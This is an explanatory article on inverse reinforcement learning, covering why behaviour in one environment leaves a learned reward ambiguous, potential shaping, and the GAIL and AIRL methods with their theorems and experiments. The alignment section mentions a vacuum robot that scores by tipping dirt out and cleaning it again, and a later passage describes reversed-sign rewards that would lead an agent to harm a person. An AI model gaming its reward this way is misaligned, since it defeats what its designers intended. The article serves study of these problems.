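# Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning: what successful imitation shows about a learned reward

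## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts from the behaviour of an expert, who may be a skilled person or an already trained program, and looks for a reward function that would account for it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what a natural system is optimizing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples of the second use, a psychologist watching a mouse in a maze and a marketer watching visitors to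 a website. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices too, though mostly from single decisions. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), IRL differs by dealing with long sequences of decisions, in which each choice changes what the agent can do next.

### The terms, on a walking robot

For a simulated robot that has to walk, the state is everything about the robot that matters at one instant, such as the angles and speeds of its joints and the tilt of its torso. An action is a setting of its motors. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and here they come from the physics of legs, floor and gravity. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so the robot's controller is a policy. The reward function might add reward for every centimetre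 of forward progress and subtract a little for energy used.

The agent maximizes the return, which adds up the rewards of an episode after discounting the later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a centimetre gained a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a centimetre gained now.

An episode's horizon is its length. The horizon is fixed if every run takes 1,000 steps whatever happens, and variable if the episode stops as soon as the robot falls, as it does in many simulators. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way of handling such early endings mathematically. This method treats the episode as continuing for ever, with the robot in an extra "absorbing state" that it cannot leave and that gives the same reward at every step. Kostrikov,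 Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observed that many imitation algorithms implicitly set this reward to zero. If every reward before the fall is above zero, the robot then gains by staying upright (a survival bonus), whatever else the reward function contains.

### Copying the actions or inferring the aim

The simplest way to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards. It trains a network on the demonstrations as labelled data, with each state as an input and the expert's action in that state as the label. Its weakness is that small errors compound once the network controls the robot. If the robot leans forward slightly more than the expert did, it enters a posture that the demonstrations hardly cover. The network predicts the right action less accurately there, so the next posture is even less familiar, and this continues until the robot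 falls.

An IRL method first infers a reward and then trains a policy to maximize it. The return scores whole episodes, so a small early deviation that leads to a fall lowers the score, and the policy can practise recovering from postures the expert never showed. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) compared behavioural cloning with their own method, GAIL, a close relative of IRL, on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid body, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. On Reacher, a task with a simple arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

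The design of the comparison disadvantaged cloning, because Ho and Ermon kept only a thinned-out sample of each demonstration. Kostrikov and colleagues repeated the set-up, keeping one time step in twenty, and remarked that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories. GAIL therefore has a real advantage when demonstration data are scarce, but a much smaller one when they are plentiful. GAIL also needs practice in the environment, which cloning does not. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL needs as few as 200 recorded expert transitions, but up to 25 million steps of the robot's own trial and error.

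### Why anyone wanted the reward

Ng and Russell wanted the reward for more than training a robot to walk like the expert; if that were the only aim, the reward could be discarded after training. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them as calling the reward, not the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The walking robot's policy, for example, is a large table of reactions tuned to one leg length and one floor roughness. If the legs were longer, most of those reactions would be wrong. The reward "move forward, spend little energy" fits on one line and still describes the task after the change, so a new round of reinforcement learning can use it to train a controller for the new body. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) similarly argue in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a recovered policy is less portable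 than a recovered reward. Amin and Singh add that an inferred reward can serve as a readable model of why the agent acts as it does.

What holds for the true reward may not hold for the reward that an algorithm infers. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm would produce a policy that performs close to the expert, even though it might never recover the expert's reward. This guarantee is useful to an engineer who needs one robot to walk on one floor, but it also means that a robot walking well is only weak evidence that the algorithm has found the expert's reward.

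AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, falls mostly in the second group. Writing the objective down by hand goes wrong easily. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Gleave's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), therefore argues for learning objectives from people, with the aim of building systems that understand human values and reliably optimize them. A reward learned for this purpose has to keep working when the agent and its surroundings change. Developers will train new agents on it, some of them better at finding unintended ways to score than the agent used when the reward was learned, and will run those agents in surroundings that no demonstration covered. A reward that produced good behaviour only with one policy in one simulator would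 fail when people began to rely on it.

### An expert who makes mistakes

The first formulations of IRL assumed that the expert acts optimally, but human demonstrators make mistakes. An optimal expert never takes an action with a lower expected return than an available alternative, so if a demonstrator stumbles even once, the assumption rules out every reward under which stumbling is worse than walking.

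Most later work therefore models an entropy-regularized expert. This expert maximizes the return plus a bonus for randomness, where the measure of randomness is the entropy of the action probabilities in each state. The expert's policy then has an exact form:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing in the same way. E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. V(s) is a softened maximum of the Q values over all actions, and subtracting it makes the probabilities sum to one.

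Suppose that in some posture the robot can either step, with Q = 3, or shuffle, with Q = 1. V is then about 3.13, slightly above the better option, and the expert steps with probability 0.88 and shuffles with probability 0.12. If the two Q values were equal, the split would be even. How often the expert makes the mistake of shuffling therefore indicates how much worse shuffling is. A strictly optimal expert would always step, which would show only that stepping is better.

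The model also turns inference into a familiar statistical task. Any candidate reward r_θ, with adjustable numbers θ, implies a policy π_θ, and that policy gives a probability to every action in the demonstrations. One looks for the θ under which the recorded actions were most likely, which is maximum likelihood estimation. The dynamics also affect how probable a recorded episode is, but that part does not depend on θ and drops out. Gleave and Toyer derive the direction in which to adjust θ, for a likelihood that gives later actions less weight so as to agree with the discounted return:

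change in θ ∝ E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_π_θ[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)]

Here ∇r_θ is the rate at which the reward changes with θ. Let the robot's reward be θ₁ × speed + θ₂ × tilt. The formula's first component is the expert's average discounted total of speed minus the current policy's. If the expert's total is higher, θ₁ increases. The algorithm then computes a policy for the new reward, repeats the comparison, and stops when the policy's totals match the expert's for both speed and tilt.

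However, the likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy. Two rewards that imply the same policy fit the data equally well, and such pairs always exist. For example, potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to a reward, for any function Φ, without changing the policy. According to Fu and colleagues, the entropy model determines which policy explains the demonstrations but not which reward explains that policy.

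### The adversarial training loop

Each adjustment of θ in this scheme requires solving the whole reinforcement learning problem again. That is feasible for a maze with a few hundred squares, but not for a robot with many joints. Ho and Ermon asked why one should infer a reward first if the aim is only to imitate.

A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted count of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Each possible occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Ho and Ermon proved that IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, yields the policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. The reward in this derivation is a Lagrange multiplier that pushes the policy's occupancy measure towards the expert's. An imitation algorithm can therefore try to match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

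Exact matching is useless with only a few demonstrations, because it would forbid the robot every posture they don't include. GAIL instead minimizes a smoother distance between the two sets of visits, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and estimates it with a classifier called the discriminator. The technique comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs.

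1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its transitions. These recordings are the rollouts.
2. Train the discriminator on the rollouts and the demonstrations together. Its output D is the probability that a transition came from the expert.
3. Turn that output into a reward, −log(1 − D). A transition with D = 0.9 earns 2.30, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69 and one with D = 0.1 earns 0.11. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the transition came from the policy; the formula here is theirs after conversion.)
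4. Improve the policy on this reward by one small step of reinforcement learning, with a limit on how far the policy may move, then go back to the first step.

Early in training, the robot topples after a few steps and the discriminator easily separates its transitions from the expert's. The policy receives more reward for the transitions that look most like the expert's, so its gait improves and the discriminator has to find finer differences. AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses the same training loop, but its discriminator includes an explicit reward term that can be read out at the end.

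In the ideal case, the final reward in a successful GAIL run no longer separates good steps from bad ones. For a given state and action, the best possible discriminator outputs the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's frequencies. Once the policy matches the expert, this output is one half everywhere, so every transition earns the same reward of 0.69. Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

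### What the score belongs to

To measure success, experimenters usually choose a task whose true reward they know. They train an expert on that reward, hide the reward from the imitation algorithm, run the loop, and add up the true reward the resulting policy collects. Ho and Ermon report their results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

That number measures the policy, which was trained on a long series of rewards, each fitted to the policy's faults at the time. The result also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the formula that turned D into a reward, and the rule that ended an episode at a fall. The procedure never tests whether the final reward could have trained a walker by itself. Kostrikov and colleagues found it hard to attribute a policy's performance to the learned reward in GAIL, because the reinforcement learning algorithm can often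 solve the task as long as the reward is positive at every step. A robot rewarded for every moment it stays upright may learn to walk from that alone. A score close to the expert's therefore does not by itself show how much the content of the reward contributed.

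## Why behaviour in one environment does not settle the reward

Even unlimited demonstrations in one environment can leave an expert's reward undetermined. Suppose an observer knows the dynamics exactly and has watched the expert long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. She still cannot work out the reward, because many different rewards would have produced the same behaviour. These rewards make up the feasible set, and a better learning algorithm does not make the set smaller.

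### Which rewards make a policy optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the feasible set exactly for an expert who acts optimally. Their environment has finitely many states, and the reward R depends only on the state. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action a, and let P_π be the same table when the agent follows the expert's policy π. As Amin and Singh restate the result, π is optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

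(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The second half of this expression is the value of each state, which is the expected return from starting there and following π. Values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The condition therefore amounts to P_πV ≥ P_aV, which means that the expert's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The reward of the current state drops out of the comparison because the agent collects it whichever action it takes. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this step from the usual equation for optimal behaviour.

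In a world with two rooms, A and B, an agent can stay where it is or change rooms. The expert always goes to B and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, and so do 0 and 100, or −8 and −7.

A reward of zero in both rooms also satisfies the condition. In any environment, R = 0 makes its left side zero for every policy. An agent with this reward gains nothing from anything it does, so every policy is optimal for it. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can exclude this explanation. They also show why an algorithm shouldn't be required to recognize indifferent agents. An indifferent agent may behave exactly like one that wants to be in room B, so an algorithm that always identified the indifferent agent would have to misjudge the other. Their definition of success therefore exempts the constant reward.

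Behaviour also leaves the reward's scale and zero point undetermined. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward in every state, does not change how an optimal expert behaves. Adding a constant c raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), so no comparison between states changes (unless the agent can end the episode early, a case covered in a later section). Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. By convention, they subtract the lowest reward and divide by the range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). For an entropy-regularized expert, only the constant is undetermined, because doubling all rewards would make the expert choose the better action more often, which the observer would notice.

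Even after the reward's units are fixed, behaviour in one environment can fit more than one reward. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x leads that way. Both rewards make the observed policy optimal. They would lead to different behaviour in a maze where x was far away and y close by, but in the original maze the agent never has to choose between x and y.

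To pick one reward from the many, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This rule always returns an answer, but the data give no reason to choose that answer over the other feasible rewards. Amin and Singh measured how far off the answer can be. On 10-by-10 grids, they gave one random square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest 0. They applied the rule to the agent's complete policy in one maze at a time, trying 100 random mazes and ten penalty strengths. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the largest error at any square was above 5, which is more than half the highest reward.

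### Rewards that differ by a potential

Engineers who design rewards have also found that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so they add small rewards along the way, such as one for getting closer to the goal. Badly chosen additions change what the agent ends up doing. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, does not change the optimal policy.

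The proof takes a few lines. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the additions contribute

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1. Every state in between appears twice. The step into s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and the step out of s₁ subtracts Φ(s₁) with a discount weight of γ, so the two cancel. The same happens at s₂ and at each later state. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing as the episode goes on for ever. If the episode ends, the term is zero by the condition that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build into their definition: Φ must be 0 at terminal states. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

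Suppose γ = 0.9 and an episode passes through states with potentials 5, 2 and 7 before ending in a terminal state with potential 0. Shaping adds −3.2, +4.3 and −7 to the rewards for the three steps, and the discounted sum of these additions is −3.2 + 3.87 − 5.67 = −5. An episode that went straight from the first state to the terminal one would also receive 0 − 5 = −5. The additions have no connection with what the agent is trying to achieve, and a different Φ could reverse their signs, but someone who read the shaped reward as a description of the agent's aims would think that the agent dislikes the first step and enjoys the second.

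The proof also covers entropy-regularized experts, because shaping lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same Φ(s), and the expert's action probabilities depend only on the differences between those values.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the reward other than potential shaping or rescaling may lead to a worse policy in some environment. An observer who has watched the expert in just one environment faces more ambiguity than this result allows, because the reward only has to fit behaviour there. Skalse and colleagues show that, for an optimal expert, one may assign any value to each state, choose rewards for the expert's actions that produce those values, and give all other actions any lower reward. If an expert walker never falls, for example, the penalty for a fall could be tiny or a million points without changing her behaviour.

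### One free number for every state

An entropy-regularized expert gives more away, since the frequency of a mistake indicates its cost. This makes the entropy model the most favourable of the standard assumptions for an observer, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determined exactly what remains unknown under it. Their model includes a temperature λ, the weight the expert puts on randomness, which was 1 in the formulas of the previous section. Dividing Q − V by λ in the earlier formula for the policy, taking logarithms and writing out Q gives, after rearranging,

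r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows the policy, the discount factor and the dynamics. She does not know V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v can take its place. For each choice of v there is exactly one reward,

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

and an expert with that reward has v as its value function and π as its policy. The feasible set consists of these rewards and no others.

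Counting the unknowns gives the same result. A grid with 100 squares and five actions has 500 rewards to determine. The five action probabilities in each square sum to one, so the policy provides four independent numbers per square, or 400 in total. The 100 numbers it leaves undetermined are the values v(s), one for each square.

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which leaves r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). In the earlier example of a robot that steps with probability 0.88 and shuffles with probability 0.12, this reward is −0.13 for stepping and −2.13 for shuffling. It is the expert's policy written on a logarithmic scale, with no term for speed, energy or any other aim, and an agent can follow it without looking ahead. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in this way.

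Behaviour depends on Q, which combines an action's immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to. From the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, the observer learns that stepping has a Q 2 units higher than shuffling. She cannot tell whether those 2 units come from immediate reward or from reward expected later because of a better posture.

Any two rewards in this feasible set differ by potential shaping, where Φ is the difference between their value functions and Φ(s′) is averaged over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues find that if rewards may also depend on the next state, they can differ in one more way. When an action can lead to several states, the reward can be raised for reaching some of them and lowered for others, as long as the average stays the same. The reward for transitions that never happen can be anything.

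### Swapping what the actions do

None of this matters to someone who only wants a good policy in the original environment. A small example shows how it can matter when the environment changes. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. From the start, action a leads to a goal state worth 1 and action b leads to another state worth 0. The episode ends after either state. The agent collects the goal's reward one step after the start, so the reward's discounted value at the start is 0.9.

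Now consider an alternative reward that gives 0 for taking a, −0.9 for taking b, and nothing in either of the two later states.

| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a, original dynamics | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value of b, original dynamics | 0 | −0.9 |
| Value of a, actions swapped | 0 | 0 |
| Value of b, actions swapped | 0.9 | −0.9 |

In the original environment, a is worth 0.9 more than b under both rewards. Under either reward, an optimal expert takes a, and an entropy-regularized expert with λ = 1 takes a with probability 0.71. Training a new agent from scratch on the alternative reward in the same environment would not expose the problem either, because that agent would also learn to take a.

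If the effects of the actions are then swapped so that b leads to the goal, an agent trained on the true reward switches to b, while an agent trained on the alternative reward continues to take a and never reaches the goal. This is because the alternative reward favours the action that was good in the old environment, whether or not it still leads to the goal.

The alternative reward is a shaped version of the true reward, with Φ equal to 1 at the goal, 0.9 at the start and 0 at the other state. By the shaping theorem, shaping is safe in every environment when the added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. In that form, the alternative reward gives 0 for moving from the start to the goal and −0.9 for moving from the start to the other state, and after the swap an agent trained on it correctly takes b. A learner that instead attaches rewards to actions stores 0 for a and −0.9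 for b. Under the original dynamics a always led to the goal, so no observation could distinguish the two versions.

Skalse and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any table of numbers for states and actions, there is a reward that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly under the old dynamics and whose average under the new dynamics equals the table wherever the dynamics have changed. An agent trained on this reward in the new environment could do almost anything. As they acknowledge, the proof requires rewards that may depend on the next state. It also shows only that such rewards exist. A particular algorithm might still tend to find a more sensible reward in the feasible set, but the demonstrations would not be the reason.

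### Not knowing how the expert plans

The discussion so far assumes that the observer knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, either by maximizing it or by maximizing it with a known amount of randomness. Every IRL algorithm needs a model of this kind, but Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the real relation between human preferences and behaviour is very complex.

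Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens when an observer tries to infer a person's planning along with the reward, instead of assuming a model of the planning. They describe a person as a reward paired with a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and plan badly, or want to lose and plan well. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce the same policy.

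The usual response to such a result is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and found that this preference favours the wrong pairs. One such pair combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for every other. A short program can build either pair from the person's policy. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. These two pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

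A realistic account of a person is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. Such an account would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number that people have just seen shifts the price they will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. The measure also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest. They answer that such a language would be unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

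Their argument about reversed signs does not depend on that conjecture. For any planner and reward that together explain a person's behaviour, one can build a second pair by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before planning. The second pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and is almost as simple, but it attributes to the person the opposite of every preference. An agent that maximised the reversed reward would do the person as much harm as it could.

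This argument has less force against laboratory experiments, where the expert is usually a program that the experimenters trained on a known reward. It applies to human demonstrators, but even there it does not make inference hopeless, since people regularly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about roughly rational behaviour that do not come from observation alone, and that an algorithm would need to start from similar ones. The entropy model uses one such assumption, that better actions are more likely. This rules out the reversed pair, but the model's conclusions about human preferences depend on how accurate the assumption is.

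Even a milder departure from the standard model, such as a different form of discounting, causes problems. IRL researchers usually assume exponential discounting, with the weights γᵗ used so far. Behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home at any point 0. With k = 1, the full plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers it to going home. Once they have paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they now prefer to go home.

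The person's behaviour depends on how she handles this change of mind. If she sticks to her first plan, she buys the membership and exercises. If she fails to foresee the change, she buys it and then goes home. If she foresees the change, she never buys it. The same reward leads to three different behaviours. If an observer saw her buy a membership and go home, and assumed that she discounts exponentially and plans optimally, the observer would have to conclude that she does not mind paying for a membership she does not use.

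Knowing exactly what kind of planner the expert is does not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate show this for almost any environment in which episodes have a bounded length and actions affect where the agent goes. Suppose the expert weights a reward one step away by some factor other than γ. Then for every true reward, another reward explains the expert's behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. The observer therefore cannot count on finding the policy that would be best for the expert under that discounting.

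A variation on the two-action example shows why the discount factor matters. Action b now gives an immediate reward of 0.5, while a still leads to the goal, which gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, a is worth 0.9 and b is worth 0.5. An alternative reward of 0 for a, −0.4 for b and 0 at the goal has the same gap of 0.4 between the actions, so it explains the same behaviour. For a new agent with γ = 0.4, the goal is worth only 0.4 at the start, so the agent should take b under the true reward, but it still takes a under the alternative.

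If the observer has to guess the discount factor, a wrong guess can lead her to a false reward that looks well supported. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied several experts who share one reward but look ahead to different degrees, like intensive-care teams that take patients off ventilators at different speeds. With the wrong discount factors, an IRL method in the entropy model may find no reward that fits all the experts, or it may find exactly one, up to a constant, that fits them all but is not the true reward. In their experiments with more than two experts, however, only a narrow range of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so in many cases the data could determine both the discount factors and the reward.

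### What could narrow the feasible set

An observer can exclude some rewards in advance, for example by allowing only those that depend on the state alone. Such a reward cannot include the 0.9 penalty for taking b in the first two-action example, because the reward at the start is the same whichever action the agent takes. The expert's preference for a must then come from the goal having a higher reward than the other state, and an agent trained on such a reward takes b after the swap.

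She can also collect more varied behaviour. Seeing the expert once more after the swap would rule out the alternative reward. Cao and colleagues proved that an entropy-regularized expert's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify its reward up to a constant.

Neither approach rules out a reward with its sign reversed. Reversing a state-only reward gives another state-only reward, which, paired with the reversed planner, predicts the same behaviour in every environment. With human demonstrators, the observer also needs an assumption about how people plan, which she cannot get from any amount of watching.

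## The case that a restricted reward can be robust

Restricting the learner to rewards that depend only on the state is easier than collecting more varied behaviour, since it needs no second environment. Fu and colleagues built AIRL around this restriction, and they argue that if the expert's true reward also depends only on the state, demonstrations from one environment can be enough to find a reward that still works after the dynamics change. They support this with proofs and a few experiments, including one in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to crawl after losing the use of two legs.

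### What the discriminator learns without the restriction

AIRL alternates between training a policy and training a discriminator, as GAIL does, but it gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Training adjusts the function f. The program already knows π(a|s), the probability that the current policy gives to the action, and fills it in. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Because D/(1 − D) equals exp f divided by π,

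log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The term −log π(a|s) is large for actions that the policy rarely takes, and its average over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy. The policy therefore maximizes f plus an entropy bonus, just as an entropy-regularized expert does with its own reward.

For the best possible discriminator, D/(1 − D) is the expert's frequency of a state and action divided by the policy's, so

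f(s,a) = log π(a|s) + log(expert's frequency / policy's frequency)

Once the policy matches the expert, the last term is zero and f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. D is then one half everywhere, as in GAIL. Unlike GAIL's reward, f is not constant, because it must offset the π in the formula.

For an entropy-regularized expert, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of the action. This f is the short-sighted reward from the previous section, with v = 0 in every state. It rewards a walking robot for doing what the expert would have done in each posture, and if the robot's legs change, it still rewards the old gait. Fu and colleagues call such a reward heavily entangled with the dynamics.

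### A separate term for the shaping

Their remedy is to split f into a reward term g and a shaping term built from a second learned function, h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If the environment is deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the expert's advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Training can therefore reach the required f by setting g to the true reward and h to the expert's value function. After training, one keeps g and discards h.

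The two-action example from the previous section, in which only action a leads to the goal, shows how this works. The expert takes a with probability 0.71, so f has to be −0.34 for a and −1.24 for b. Both actions start in the same state, so g is the same for both and the gap of 0.9 has to come from γh(s′). With γ = 0.9, h must be 1 higher at the goal than at the other state. From either of these states the agent can only go on to the end of the episode, which it does with probability 1, so f must be 0 there. With h set to zero at the end, g has to equal h in both states, which makes g 1 at the goal and 0 at the other state. When the actions are swapped so that b leads to the goal, a new agent trained on g takes b.

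The extra term does not help if g can also depend on the action. Training can then set g(s,a) to log π(a|s) and h to zero, which fits the demonstrations just as well and gives the entangled reward again.

### What the theorems establish

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards lead to the same optimal policy under all of those dynamics. In Theorem 5.1, they assume that the true reward depends only on the state and that the environment meets a "decomposability condition". They conclude that if IRL finds any state-only reward that makes the expert's policy optimal in that environment, this reward differs from the true reward only by a constant and is therefore disentangled for all dynamics.

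The condition holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

To see why this matters, let e(s) be the learned reward minus the true one. Both rewards produce the same policy, so they differ by potential shaping with some potential Φ, and for every action

e(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

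The left side is the same for all actions, so the average of Φ over the next states must be too. If each action has only one possible outcome, all states reachable from s in one step have the same Φ. Linked states therefore have the same Φ, and if all states are linked, Φ is a constant k and e(s) is (γ − 1)k everywhere. This constant is harmless unless the agent can end the episode early.

A chessboard with two white and two black squares violates the condition. At every step the agent must move to a neighbouring square, which always has the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. One white square has a reward of 1 and the other squares have 0. Adding 10 to the reward of both black squares does not change the expert's behaviour, because the agent spends every second step on black whatever it does. An observer therefore cannot detect the addition. If the agent may later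 stand still, it will stay on the rewarded white square under the true reward, but on a black square under the altered one.

If the expert could have stood still during the demonstrations, each square would have led both to itself and to its neighbours, which would have linked the colours. Fu and colleagues mention such "self transitions" as a way to satisfy the condition, and state that their test environments satisfy it.

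The proof has a gap when outcomes are random, because then only the averages of Φ have to agree. Suppose that in a world of three rooms, action a leads to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability and action b leads to room 3, wherever the agent is. All three rooms are linked, but lowering the reward of room 1 by 1 and raising that of room 2 by 1 has no effect on the expert, who cannot choose between them. The change could affect an agent that can choose which room to enter. In a further theorem about AIRL itself, Fu and colleagues show that g recovers the true reward and h the value function, each up to a constant. This theorem avoids the problem because it assumes deterministic dynamics. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible f.

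Under Theorem 5.2, which is meant as the converse, any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. This is too strong as worded, because shaping based on the state the agent actually reaches depends on the next state and is still safe under all dynamics, by the shaping theorem of 1999. The proof relies on swapping two actions, as in the previous section, and covers only rewards attached to actions. So a learner that may attach rewards to actions has no guarantee of robustness, but some rewards that depend on more than the current state are robust too.

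The theorems also do not cover true rewards that depend on more than the state. A penalty for energy use, for example, depends on the action, so g(s) cannot express it directly.

### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tried the method on small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one state and 0 elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. When they drew new transition probabilities, a policy computed for the learned reward did as well as one computed for the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and the policy computed for it under the new probabilities was only slightly better than random.

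The proof for deterministic dynamics does not cover these problems, because their outcomes were random, but the success is still unsurprising. The average of Φ has to be the same for all four actions in each state, which gives three equations per state and 48 in all, with only 16 unknown values of Φ. When the probabilities are drawn at random, constant functions will almost always be the only solutions.

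The next test used a point that moves through a two-dimensional maze to a goal. In the demonstrations the point had to go left around a wall, and in the changed maze it had to go right. Fu and colleagues froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it in the changed maze. Only the reward from state-only AIRL produced a policy that reached the goal consistently. Policies trained on action-dependent rewards followed the old path, which was now blocked.

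Then they changed the agent's body. The expert was a four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the test environment shrank and disabled its two front legs. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the disabled joints are about 150 times harder to move than the others, because their gear ratio is 1 instead of 150. The comparison included GAN-GCL, a method Finn and colleagues proposed in 2016, whose discriminator judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. The scores are the true reward the disabled ant collected, averaged over five runs.

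| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL, policy moved over without retraining | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

The old gait was useless on the new body, so copying cannot explain AIRL's score. The healthy ant had run sideways. The ant trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and then crawled with its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. State-only GAN-GCL has the same restriction but still failed, and Fu and colleagues found that it could hardly learn a useful reward even for the original task.

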